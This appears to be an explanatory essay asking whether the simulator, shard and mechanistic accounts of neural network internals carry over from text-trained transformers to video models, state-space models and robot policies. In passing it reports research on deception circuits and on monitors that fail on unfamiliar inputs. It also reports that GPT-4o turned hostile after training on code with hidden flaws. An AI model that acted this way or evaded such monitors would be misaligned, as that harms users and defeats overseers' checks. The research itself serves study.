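# Do the standard accounts of neural network cognition depend on text and on transformers?

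## What are the three accounts, and on which networks were they built?

Neural networks are computer programs that learn their behaviour from data. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their research survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A finished network can therefore do things that nobody could explain by reading its code. This troubles researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Since 2020, they have described what goes on inside networks in three main ways. On the simulator account, a model that has learned to predict data is best understood as simulating the processes that produced the data. On the shard account, training by reward produces many influences on decisions, each active in its own kind of situation, rather than a single overall goal. On the mechanistic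 account, a researcher can explain a network's behaviour by finding the features it represents and the circuits that connect them, much as an engineer might figure out how an undocumented program works.

Someone could accept all three accounts, because they address different questions. The simulator account concerns what a model's output is, the shard account where a system's dispositions come from, and the mechanistic account how a computation runs. Only the simulator account began as a theory of large language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most discussion of all three now concerns these models, so a newcomer could easily assume the other two began that way as well.

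### Networks, training and transformers

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A layer of the network multiplies these by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as turning negative numbers into zero. Each layer's output is the next layer's input. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and the activations are the numbers that the units produce for a particular input. The weights stay fixed after training, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

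Training sets a network's weights, which start out random. The network processes an example, and a formula measures how far its output is from the desired one, such as the correct label for an image. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This happens millions or billions of times. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of right answers. The system acts and receives a reward, and the algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to it.

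Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the one that came next in the original text. To write new text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Nearly all well-known language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 blocks. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any depth is the original token's vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. This vector is called the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory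 of deep learning, describes it as a shared communication channel, since later blocks can use what earlier blocks added. According to the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), the name became popular through mechanistic research.

A block contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately, and an attention layer, which moves information between tokens. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), each head reads the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, selects which positions to draw on, gathers information from those and writes it into the current stream. When a model processes the word "she", for instance, a head may bring over information from a woman's name twenty words back. Every earlier position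 remains available in full, up to the length of text that the model can take in.

### The simulator account

The simulator account dates from 2022 and comes from janus, a pseudonymous alignment researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. Older writing on advanced AI had sorted systems into agents that pursue their own goals, oracles that answer questions, and tools that do set jobs. GPT-3 fitted none of these categories well. It would draft one general's plan of attack and then, given a different opening, the opposing general's plan, with no sign that it favoured either side. Asked a question, it might answer, or it might add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

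janus proposed to keep the model apart from the characters in its output. A simulacrum is a character, agent or process that the model produces as it runs, and the model stands to its simulacra roughly as the laws of physics stand to the things that move under them. The same laws govern a fox and a rabbit, and it would be odd to ask which of the two the laws want to win. Likewise, a goal that shows up in the text belongs, on this account, to a simulacrum and need not belong to the model.

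janus based this account on long first-hand use of GPT-3, including continuous texts that ran to hundreds of pages, and had also played with earlier recurrent networks that produced text letter by letter. This evidence was about behaviour, since janus did not look inside a network for a simulation. But janus applied the word "simulator" to any model that learns by predicting its data, whatever the architecture, and named pixels and game states as possible data alongside language. The definition has therefore included video models from the start, although the evidence came from text models.

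### The shard account

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published the shard account, which was about people, in the same year. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, summarized it briefly in *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. The summary gives two theories from neuroscience as the account's starting points. One is predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. The other is that the brain learns by reinforcement.

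The summary uses friendship as an example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. After enough of these events, the person has a "friendship-shard", an influence that pushes them towards the friend's company when the friend is nearby and is otherwise inactive. A shard is any influence built up by similar reinforcement events and active in similar situations. Pope and Turner claim that human values consist of shards, and that the quirks and inconsistencies of human behaviour follow from how shards interact.

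That account does not involve artificial networks. An essay titled *Shard Theory*, which asks whether the account is true of humans, connects it to AI by analogy, noting that AI systems often learn by reinforcement too, so the same might apply to them. An overview with the same main title, *Shard Theory*, presents the account as a research programme on reinforcement learners in general, with predictions about artificial systems as well as humans. The account relies on reward and assumes neither text nor a transformer. But a theory of brains is only indirect evidence about machines, and how much carries over depends on how closely engineered reinforcement learning resembles what the brain does.

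### The mechanistic account

The mechanistic account has the longest experimental record, and it began with an image network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a study of InceptionV1, which classifies photographs. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, meaning that it applies the same small set of weights to every patch of the image. The paper makes three claims, which it calls speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in its activations, meaning particular combinations of neurons (often just one neuron). The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which a researcher can read as algorithms. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

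Their most careful case is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves, each at a different angle. Images generated by computer to excite one of these neurons are full of curves, and so are the photographs that excite it most. Slowly rotating a photograph makes one neuron stop responding and its neighbour in the family start. The positive weights leading into each neuron form a curve, and when the researchers set weights by hand based on their understanding of the neurons, the result behaved much like the original. Together, these results are about as strong as evidence for a feature gets. The researchers also found a small circuit in a later layer, where a neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom.

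Olah and colleagues also found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The network spreads its car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs, presumably because this fits more features into the available neurons. They called this spreading "superposition", and it is the main reason later researchers stopped relying on single neurons. They described their evidence for universality as "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors and one other simple feature recur in several networks, including AlexNet and VGG19. All of these were vision models, so the finding supports transfer only from one image network to another.

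The move to transformers came a year later, with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The team, which included Olah, worked at the AI company Anthropic and analyzed toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They discovered induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token, look up what followed it and raise the probability that the same thing follows again. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs".

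Elhage and colleagues judged that the older method had to be "significantly rethought" for language models, because convolutional networks have nothing like an attention head and because single neurons have no special status in the residual stream. The stream also allowed a new kind of analysis. Since every layer only adds to it, a researcher can split the model's output into separate contributions and trace each one. Elhage and colleagues remarked that such a purely additive stream was very unusual among network architectures. They had little success with the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. The ideas of feature and circuit come from image networks, but a good part of the present method makes use of the transformer's additive stream.

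Researchers were looking for mechanisms in networks that process text before the transformer existed. Barez and colleagues trace the field back beyond 2020, to researchers who extracted simple rule systems from recurrent networks in the 1990s, and to others who in 2015 and 2016 found single neurons in such networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

### The common tools

A probe is a small model trained to predict some variable from a network's activations. To test whether a language model encodes the grammatical role of a word, a researcher collects activations for many words whose roles are known, trains a simple classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. Success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

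Ablation tests whether a network uses a component by setting the component's activations to zero, or to some uninformative value, and measuring how much worse the output becomes. Elhage and colleagues recorded where each head attended in their two-layer model. They then ran the model again with those attention patterns held fixed and the heads' outputs deleted, and restored the outputs in stages from saved values. Most of the benefit came from heads acting individually, and information passed through two heads in a row added little. Ablation can mislead in a large network, because other components may compensate for the missing one.

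Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Researchers save the activations from the first run and insert them into the second, one layer or position at a time. If the answer changes to "Paris", the inserted activations carried the information that decides it.

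Steering changes a network's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs, without retraining. Usually this means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. Barez and colleagues give the example of a single direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request. They caution that this direction may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal, and that steering that works on one model may fail on another.

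Probes and steering require the researcher to name the variable in advance, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites activations as sums of a few of them. A researcher then inspects the inputs on which each feature is active. By mid-2024 researchers had applied the method to models with billions of weights. According to the survey, many of the features are much easier to interpret than neurons, but many may play no causal part in what the model does, so a feature still needs to be tested by steering or ablation.

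All of these tools can be applied to any network whose activations researchers can record and alter, so finding some readable features with a sparse autoencoder in a new kind of model is weak evidence that the mechanistic account holds there.

### The newer kinds of network

Models that take in images as well as text usually consist of a language model with an image network in front. The image network cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, and the language model processes these vectors alongside its text tokens. Its output is still mostly text.

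Video world models learn from video to predict or represent how a scene develops, sometimes given actions such as turning a steering wheel. Some generate future frames, while others predict only a compressed representation of what comes next.

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy, meaning a network that turns what a robot senses into actions. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs arm and gripper movements. Engineers usually start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, many of them remotely controlled by people.

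Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and store information about the past in a state of fixed size, which they update at every step. Unlike transformers, which use attention, they cannot look back at earlier positions to recover information the state has lost. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, are a recent relative with a simpler update rule that makes training on long sequences fast. Most of those built for language are trained like transformers, by next-token prediction on the same sort of text, which makes the two convenient to compare.

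Diffusion language models generate text without following left-to-right order. The common type is trained to restore masked tokens in real text. To generate a passage, it starts with every token masked and fills in many positions over several steps. Most diffusion language models are still transformers, with attention that runs in both directions.

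## What could depend on text, on next-token prediction or on the transformer, and why does it matter?

Most of this research was done on transformer language models trained to predict the next token in human writing. A finding in such a model could be due to the text, the prediction task, the transformer architecture, a combination of these, or something that all neural networks share, and the finding alone does not show which.

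Human writing is unusual training data because people with beliefs and goals produced it. To predict a quarrel in a novel, a model has to learn something about how people quarrel, which it couldn't learn from footage of waves. Next-token prediction is an unusual objective because the model never acts on its own output during training. The text continues as its author wrote it whatever the model predicts, so the model gains nothing by trying to steer the text towards an ending that is easier to predict. A reinforcement learner does act, and its training can strengthen actions that are rewarded only many steps later. The transformer architecture determines where information is located in the network and how it moves.

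A claim can depend on text, next-token prediction or the transformer because it refers to them, or only because the evidence for it comes from models that use them. When Olah and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions, they didn't mention text, tokens or transformers, so the claim could be true of any network. But only experiments on a particular robot policy can show whether it is true of that policy.

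### What each account assumes

janus set out the simulator account in an essay, Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022). The strict form of its definition requires a training penalty of a certain kind, which statisticians call a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a model gets the lowest average penalty by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose "tea" follows "a cup of" in 70% of cases, and the model gives "tea" the probability q. If we lump all other words together, its average penalty is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. The same reasoning works for the next frame of a video or the next state of a game.

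janus also listed six properties of GPT and checked which other systems share them. Only one other system on the list had all six: the part of some reinforcement learners that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. Such a predictor is a small world model. It need not involve text or a transformer.

The characters, however, depend on the training data. Much of the account's relevance to safety comes from the idea that one model can produce many human-like agents with different goals. To produce agents, a model needs data with agents in it, and to produce human-like ones, it needs data about humans. A model trained only on footage of waves would still be a simulator by janus's definition, but it would have no characters.

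The shard account depends on reward and on what CHAI calls credit assignment, the step that singles out the thoughts that led to the reward. A model that has only ever predicted tokens has no history of reward, so the account explains little about it until someone trains it further with reinforcement learning.

The mechanistic account makes general claims, but not all its methods are general. Elhage and colleagues multiply the weights with which one layer writes to the residual stream by the weights with which a later layer reads from it. The product, which they call virtual weights, describes the direct effect of one layer on the other, even with thirty layers in between. This works because the stream only adds up what the layers write to it, apart from a rescaling step that they treat separately. They note that ResNets, image networks with a similar stream, apply a non-linear function either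 to the stream itself or whenever a layer reads from it, which a single product of weights cannot capture.

| Account | Premise | Needs human text? | Needs next-token prediction? | Needs a transformer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Training favours true probabilities for the data | No | No, but some form of prediction | No |
| Simulator | The model can extend its own output step by step | No | No, but outputs must serve as inputs | No |
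| Simulator | One model produces many agents with different goals | No, but data that contain many agents | No | No |
| Simulator | These agents think and act like people | Yes, or other records of people | No | No |
| Shard | Reward strengthens the computations that led to it | No | No; it needs reinforcement | No |
| Shard | Each influence is active in situations like those that built it | No | No | No |
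| Mechanistic | Features correspond to directions in activations | No | No | No |
| Mechanistic | Weights connect features into readable circuits | No | No | No |
| Mechanistic | Similar features and circuits form in different networks | No | No | No |
| Mechanistic | The output splits into a sum of contributions from layers | No | No | Partly: it needs an additive stream |
| Mechanistic | Attention heads carry information between positions | No | No | Partly: it needs attention |
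| Mechanistic | The next token shows what the model is about to do | No | Yes, or something close to it | No |

A "no" in this table means that the premise makes sense without the property, not that anyone has confirmed the premise in a network that lacks it.

### What it means for something to transfer

"Transfer" can refer to the vocabulary, the method, the finding or the safety conclusion, and people often confuse them. Suppose a researcher has found a direction that controls refusal in a chat model and now turns to a robot policy. The vocabulary transfers without any experiment, because she can simply describe the robot as "refusing". The method transfers if she can compute a direction from the robot's activations, add it back in and measure what happens. The finding transfers only if a single direction controls whether the robot declines an instruction. The safety conclusion, that a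 monitor on this direction would catch the robot before it did harm, requires still more, because a robot can scald someone by misjudging the weight of a pan, without any decision to comply or refuse.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives an example of a method that transferred from one type of attention to another when the finding did not. In standard multi-head attention, every head computes its own keys and values, the numbers that determine which positions it attends to and what information it takes from them. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. The researchers ran a causal test on individual heads and recorded how often the model's answer flipped. The most influential head had a flip rate of 43% to 63% in models with multi-head attention, but only 20% in models with grouped-query attention.

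The test worked on both designs, but the result that a single head often decides the answer did not carry over. A monitor built around one such head might therefore not work on the other design. Both designs are transformers, so a finding about one kind of transformer may not hold for another. Grouping may not be the whole cause, because models with the two kinds of attention also tend to differ in age and training data.

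The same paper compares how similarly different models arrange the same inputs, on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and rescaling. Similarity averaged 0.875 in the layers before the models settle on an answer and 0.274 afterwards. The paper therefore predicts that findings about how models process input, such as induction heads, will generalize, and that findings about reasoning in late layers mostly will not. This prediction deserves some caution because it rests on overall similarity. The paper also reports features that the models share but that do not cause the answer, so similarity is a poor guide to what a network uses.

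*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) matches most features of a Mamba model to features of a Pythia transformer, and concludes that circuit analysis and steering will probably work well on state-space models too. That may be right, but two networks can have the same feature and use it differently, so matching features don't establish that the circuits match.

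Drawing a safety conclusion from a finding is risky even when the network stays the same. Barez and colleagues describe a researcher who searches for deception circuits in a sparse autoencoder or some other simplified copy of a model and finds none. The original may still contain them, because the copy can produce the same output through a different mechanism. They also warn that monitors and steering vectors that work on familiar inputs can degrade badly on unfamiliar ones. A camera on a moving arm will produce many unfamiliar inputs.

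### The question as interpretability researchers pose it

Most of the methods that Barez and colleagues survey come from work on transformers that predict the next token. They list as an open problem whether their field's concepts, tools and findings are specific to transformers or reflect something more general about how neural networks compute.

Circuits might be easier to separate in convolutional networks than in transformers, since each convolution uses only a small patch of its input. But large studies of superposition and circuits in modern convolutional networks are scarce. Nobody has established in general how state-space and recurrent models store information in their state, whether they pack many features into the same numbers, or how best to trace a cause through a long series of updates. Researchers have adapted steering, model editing and circuit evaluation to Mamba and to RWKV,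 a recurrent language model, with mixed success.

Diffusion models are trained on an objective other than next-token prediction. Many interpretability experiments use the next token as a sign of behaviour, for example by checking whether "yes" or "no" is more probable after a harmful request. A diffusion language model may have no single next token to check.

They also discuss a smaller change, the mixture-of-experts model, which is now common among large transformers. It replaces an MLP with 8 to 256 or more smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each input to a few of them. This interferes with activation patching. When a researcher inserts saved activations at one layer, the routers in later layers may send the input to different experts. If the answer then changes, it is hard to tell whether the inserted information caused this directly or by changing which experts were used.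 Searching for circuits also takes more computation because there are so many possible paths.

Yet mixture-of-experts models may be easier to understand in other respects. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that individual experts specialize in narrow tasks, and cites earlier work on toy models in which superposition decreased as routing became sparser. If that also holds in large models, the mechanistic account describes mixture-of-experts models rather well even though one of its standard methods works badly on them, so the method's performance is a poor test of the account.

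### Why the three factors are hard to separate

Data, objective and architecture each have two options, which makes eight kinds of network, and text-trained transformers that predict the next token are one of them. Ideally, researchers would train all eight with the same budget and look for the same thing in each. In practice they mostly study networks that someone built for another purpose, and these cover the eight kinds unevenly. Most video models are transformers, most robot policies start from a text-trained model, and most state-space models learn from text.

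This limits what a success can show. If the same feature turns up in Mamba and in a transformer, the feature does not depend on attention, but it may still come from the text both models were trained on. If a robot policy has a direction for "slowly", that direction may have come from the robot data or be left over from the language model the engineers started with. Only a comparison with a policy never trained on text could show which.

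| Test system | Data other than human writing? | Objective other than next-token prediction? | Architecture other than a transformer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello model | Yes: lists of game moves | No | No |
| Small video-like worlds | Yes: simulated scenes | Partly: often the next frame or state | Usually no |
| Video encoders | Yes: video | Yes: often hidden parts of a clip | Usually no |
| Diffusion language models | No | Yes: masked tokens | Usually no |
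| Mamba | Usually no | Usually no | Yes: a state of fixed size |
| Maze and Sokoban agents | Yes: images or grids of a game | Yes: reward | Yes: convolutional or recurrent |
| Robot policies | Partly: robot recordings on top of text and images | Partly: recorded movements, sometimes as tokens | Usually no |

A maze agent differs from a language model in all three factors, so a finding from language models that also holds in the agent probably does not depend on any of them. If the finding does not hold, the cause could be any of the three factors or the agent's small size. The Othello model and Mamba each change only one factor, so a failure in either is easier to interpret, but a success rules out less.

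### Agreement between the accounts

Shared dependence also matters when the accounts support one another, because agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks if they all depend on text, next-token prediction or the transformer. For example, three accounts can each support the claim that an assistant's good manners in ordinary conversation are a poor guide to how it will behave in a strange situation. On the simulator account, the manners belong to a character, and another prompt may call up a different one. On the shard account, reward in ordinary conversations built up the manners, and the relevant shards may be inactive elsewhere. A mechanistic researcher might add that the manners rely on a direction in the activations that unusual inputs fail to trigger.

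How strongly several accounts together support a claim depends on whether they could fail separately. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the odds on a claim start out even, and each of three accounts offers a piece of evidence that we would see 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Each piece is then three times as probable if the claim is true, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. If the pieces are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false, the ratios multiply, and the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

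Now suppose that all three pieces of evidence rest on the same peculiarity of text-trained transformers, so that seeing one guarantees seeing the other two. The second and third pieces then add nothing, just as three newspapers that took a story from the same news agency are no better evidence than one. The odds stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If two pieces share a peculiarity and the third is independent of it, the odds are 9 to 1, or 90%.

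The three accounts probably depend only partly on text and transformers, since the mechanistic account began with images and the shard account with people. But much of the detailed evidence for claims about present-day assistants comes from one family of models, transformers trained on text. Another experiment on that family would mostly repeat that dependence. A modest experiment on a network that uses neither text nor attention could be more informative, because it can fail for different reasons.

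### Does the restriction matter while text-trained transformers lead?

One could reasonably object that accounts of neural network cognition only need to cover the systems that people use and worry about. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes transformers that generate text from left to right as the standard choice for large language models. If the systems that people use and worry about are of this type, accounts that hold only for this type would be enough for now, and researchers could deal with other networks when these become important.

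Language model architectures have already begun to move away from the pure transformer. Attention requires a model to store keys and values for every earlier token, so memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text. The time needed to process a prompt grows roughly with the square of its length. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025) gives these memory and time demands as the reason for hybrid models, which combine attention with Mamba layers or with linear attention, a form that needs less computation and can run like a recurrent network. It lists Qwen3-Next, Nemotron Nano 2, MiniMax-Text-01 and Granite 4.0 as examples, and reports that support for such models is no longer experimental in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

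Qwen3-Next is a hybrid, with three layers of linear attention for each layer of full attention, according to the review *Qwen3.5*. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 instead use a form of attention that compresses what the model has to store. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a survey of models whose weights anyone can download, includes both among the ten main releases of January and February 2026. At least two others on that list, Qwen 3.5 and Ant Group's Ling 2.5, are also hybrids. Ling 2.5 has about a trillion weights, and its developers report 3.5 times the throughput of the older Kimi K2 on texts of 32,000 tokens, although that figure reflects the whole system and not just the attention layers.

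Hybrids are therefore in use at large scale, alongside models that use attention in every layer. They only partly weaken the objection, because they keep some attention layers and still learn from text by next-token prediction.

The objection is weaker on training data and objective than it first appears. Developers of leading assistants train them further with reinforcement learning after the next-token stage, and many of these assistants take in images, so even the standard case is no longer pure text prediction. Google DeepMind and Nvidia also develop video world models (Genie and Cosmos) and robot policies (Gemini Robotics and GR00T). It is hard to establish how many of these are in use outside laboratories, and it would be rash to call them as widespread as chat assistants. But a mistaken claim about a robot policy can lead to injury even if few robots are in use.

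Concern for safety may itself become a reason to leave the standard approach. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* keeps the transformer and the text but replaces next-token prediction with a diffusion objective. Its model routes every prediction through a set of explicit concepts that a researcher can strengthen or weaken. A left-to-right model would have to start expressing such a change at the next position, whereas this model can express it wherever in the passage it fits. Anyone who adopts this design for interpretability will have to recheck the earlier findings that used the next token as their measure.

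## What does a simulator simulate when the data are not human writing?

A model trained only on footage of waves would meet janus's definition of a simulator but produce no characters. Going through the argument in order helps show which parts of the account still apply when the data are not human writing.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts with self-supervised training, such as next-token prediction, in which the answers come from the data themselves. The sentence "The answer is a question" yields several exercises, such as predicting "answer" after "The" and then "is" after "The answer", so the answer to one exercise becomes part of the question in the next.

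Because the training penalty is lowest for the true probabilities, training pushes the model towards a rule that gives the probability of each continuation of any opening. Like the laws of physics, to which janus compares it, this rule specifies what follows from what rather than listing everything that has ever happened. A model that has learned it well can therefore continue openings that appear nowhere in its data.

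A prediction has the same form as the input, so a program can run the rule repeatedly, adding each prediction to the sequence. janus calls the resulting sequence a rollout, and it is a simulation in the sense that something develops in it over time. An image classifier can't be run this way because its output, such as the label "cat", isn't an image.

Simulacra are the things that develop in a rollout. To illustrate how they differ from the rule, janus uses the example of two people who take the same exam. If one passes and the other fails, the results are evidence of what each person knows, not of what the laws of physics can do. Likewise, a wrong answer from GPT-3 shows that one simulacrum failed, and a different prompt might produce another that succeeds. Some evidence supported this at the time. Presenting a list-sorting task as Python code had raised GPT-3's accuracy by 400%, and reordering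 the examples in a prompt had raised accuracy on another benchmark by up to 30%.

On this view, a prompt sets a starting condition more than it gives an order. What follows depends on the trained model, and a small change to the prompt can lead to a different output.

janus concludes from this that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, and with any degree of competence up to the model's own limit. janus calls this the "prediction orthogonality thesis". The model's objective does not depend on whether these agents succeed. janus notes that the thesis assumes the model ends up with the objective it was trained on, which training does not guarantee.

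janus also raised two difficulties without resolving them. An opening usually leaves out much of what determined the continuation, and many different rules may fit a limited sample equally well while disagreeing about everything outside it. Both apply to video as much as to text. A picture of a closed box doesn't show what is inside, and footage from one planet is compatible with many laws of gravity.

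### Diffusion models and adversarial networks

An appendix to janus's essay compares GPT with what it calls "quasi-simulators". Diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise, lack one of the six properties that janus lists for GPT, because they don't extend a sequence through time. janus also put a question mark against another property, whether their training leads to the true probabilities of the data. In 2022, the best-known diffusion models made still images, but many video generators now use the same method, so it has become more important to know whether they have this second property.

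During training, a diffusion model receives a noisy version *y* of a clean example *x* and has to estimate *x*. The usual penalty is the squared distance between the estimate and *x*, so the best estimate is E[*x* | *y*], the average of all clean examples that could have produced *y*, weighted by their probability given *y*. A single such average is blurry. But a model that gives the right average at every level of noise has implicitly learned the whole distribution of the data, and removing the noise in many small steps produces samples from it. A perfect diffusion model and a perfect next-frame predictor trained on the same videos would therefore generate clips from the same distribution, although only the predictor generates the frames in order.

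Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are a more serious exception. One network makes images, and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. The first learns to make images that the second classifies as real, so it never has to match a particular real example. janus mentions a GAN for anime pictures that always draws characters in poses that hide their hands, because hands are hard to draw convincingly. A GAN trained on text might similarly steer conversations away from subjects where its text would be easy to recognize as generated. A predictor can't avoid hands this way, because the data determine what it has to predict.

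The claim that a model has no incentive to steer its output depends on the training objective, and realistic output is not enough to establish it. If a developer further trains a video predictor using a judge's scores of the clips it generates, the original argument no longer applies to the resulting model.

### Which premises need writing?

None of the steps in the argument mentions an author, but the account's usual examples add several things that the steps don't supply.

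A model can learn about people's goals from data other than human writing. A model that predicts footage of a football match will do better if it represents which way each team is attacking, and a model that predicts lists of chess moves will do better if it represents what each player is trying to do.

Beliefs are harder to infer from pictures than from text. A writer can state a belief, true or false, as in "I think the shop is closed". In silent footage, a woman walks up to the shop, tries the door and turns back. Perhaps she believed it was open, or was only checking. A video model has to distinguish these possibilities only to the extent that they lead to different pictures.

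Text also has a narrator, who may be mistaken or lying. To predict text well, a model has to give false sentences a high probability wherever people tend to write them, which is why janus denies that GPT is an oracle. Video has no exact equivalent of a narrator, because a camera makes no assertions, but it does have directors and editors. In a feature film, a broken window may be made of sugar, and a cut may skip six years. A model trained on films and online clips simulates what people choose to record and keep, which is not quite the same as the physical world.

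### The author, the depicted agent and the demonstrator

When a language model continues an email, the words it produces are the simulated writer's actions. If that writer asks an accountant to transfer money and a program sends the email, the accountant receives a real request. The distinction between model and simulacrum matters most for safety in cases like this, because the model may have no interest in the money, but its output can still carry out the plan of a character who does.

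When a video model shows a burglar picking a lock, it has to predict the whole scene, including the door and everything else in view. It is easy to accept that this model has no goals of its own, but the claim matters less here because the burglar can't do anything outside the video. It would matter more if engineers turned the predicted movements into commands for a robot.

It is also harder to establish that a depicted agent has a goal. The best example comes from *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI's technical report on the video model Sora. When a caption mentions Minecraft, Sora renders the game world and also controls the player "with a basic policy". One model produces both an agent and its surroundings, as a language model does when it writes a story. But the policy may consist only of walking and looking around as players do in recordings, and OpenAI doesn't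 report testing whether the player pursues a goal.

Sora can also extend a clip backwards, and OpenAI gives three videos that begin differently and reach the same ending. Suppose the last frame shows a man holding a telephone. In the extended clip he may cross the room and pick it up, which misleadingly looks as if he had planned to make a call, when the model has generated a beginning to fit the ending. The account's description of a law that carries a starting condition forward doesn't fit this case well, because the prompt is the final condition.

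A robot policy trained on demonstrations predicts what a human operator would do next, and the robot carries out the predicted movement. According to janus, this method, called behaviour cloning, lacks the separation between simulator and simulacrum because it traditionally copies a single agent. Whether the goal belongs to the policy or to an agent that the policy simulates then makes little practical difference, since the robot only ever makes that agent's movements.

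A policy trained on many operators and many tasks is more like GPT, because the instruction can select a task much as a prompt selects a character. But people who record demonstrations usually try to complete the task. Few work against each other or do the job badly on purpose, so the data probably cover a much narrower range of goals than human writing does. janus asked whether a simulator would still differ from a reward-trained agent if all its data came from an agent optimized for reward, and left the question open. Recordings of skilled operators succeeding at their tasks are fairly close to that case.

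janus also argued that a predictor can surpass everyone it learned from, and cited the Decision Transformer, a model that predicts actions given the reward that followed them. According to janus, it matched the best methods after training on random behaviour. Researchers who had tried this on simulated walking and running tasks objected that, with random data, the model reached only 4% of the performance it achieved with expert data. A robot policy may therefore stay much closer to its demonstrators than janus's argument suggests.

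All three kinds of model share a practical problem. During training, the sequence so far comes from the data, but in use it comes from the model itself or from the results of its actions. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) note in *Genie 3*, their announcement of a Google DeepMind video model that generates a scene frame by frame, that inaccuracies tend to accumulate. Accumulated errors may lead a model to write a story in which a character forgets her own name, or to tip over a pan when acting in a kitchen.

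### Accounts that rest on characters

Later versions of the simulator account focus on the characters. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues propose describing a chat assistant as playing a part. We can then say that the character lies or fears being switched off without attributing lying or fear to the network. They use the game of twenty questions as an example. The person answering the questions picks an object at the start, but a language model in that role need not have picked one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies.

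In 2025, *Persona Vectors* identified directions in the activations of chat models for traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up, and showed that steering could strengthen or weaken a trait. *Emergent Misalignment*, from the same year, reported that GPT-4o gave hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code after it was trained to write code with hidden security flaws. Anthropic's persona selection model (2026) offers an explanation, in which pretraining teaches a model a large cast of characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, sabotaged code is evidence about the assistant's character, so training on it shifts the whole character.

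| Prediction about text models | Counterpart in a video model |
|---|---|
| Facts that the opening leaves open differ from one run to the next | Yes: when someone opens a closed box, repeated runs should show different contents |
| A direction in the activations controls a character trait | Partly: a direction might control how all depicted people behave, or only one of them |
| Training on one kind of bad behaviour brings out others | Possibly: after training on clips of shoplifting, generated people might also drive dangerously |
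| Later training selects one character that users meet every time | No: a video model has no standing character |
| Statements about fear or survival belong to a character | Not in silent video, but possibly where characters speak |

The one clear "yes" in the table gives the persona accounts little support, because any model that outputs probabilities should behave this way, with or without characters. The shoplifting experiment would be more informative. A broad change in behaviour would suggest that the model represents something like a disposition behind what people do on screen. If only the shoplifting increased, the model might just have learned to show those scenes more often. Most of the persona accounts' predictions about the assistant concern a character that developers deliberately create through conversation, and a video model has nothing comparable.

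### What do developers mean by "world simulator"?

OpenAI's report on Sora argues that scaling up video models is a promising path towards simulators of the physical and digital world and of the people and animals in it. OpenAI's page introducing Sora calls it a foundation for models that "understand and simulate the real world". The report's evidence is a set of example clips in which people and objects keep their places in space as the camera moves, a painter's strokes stay on the canvas, and a man leaves bite marks in a burger. The report also lists failures: glass doesn't shatter properly, eating doesn't always change the food, and objects sometimes appear from nowhere.

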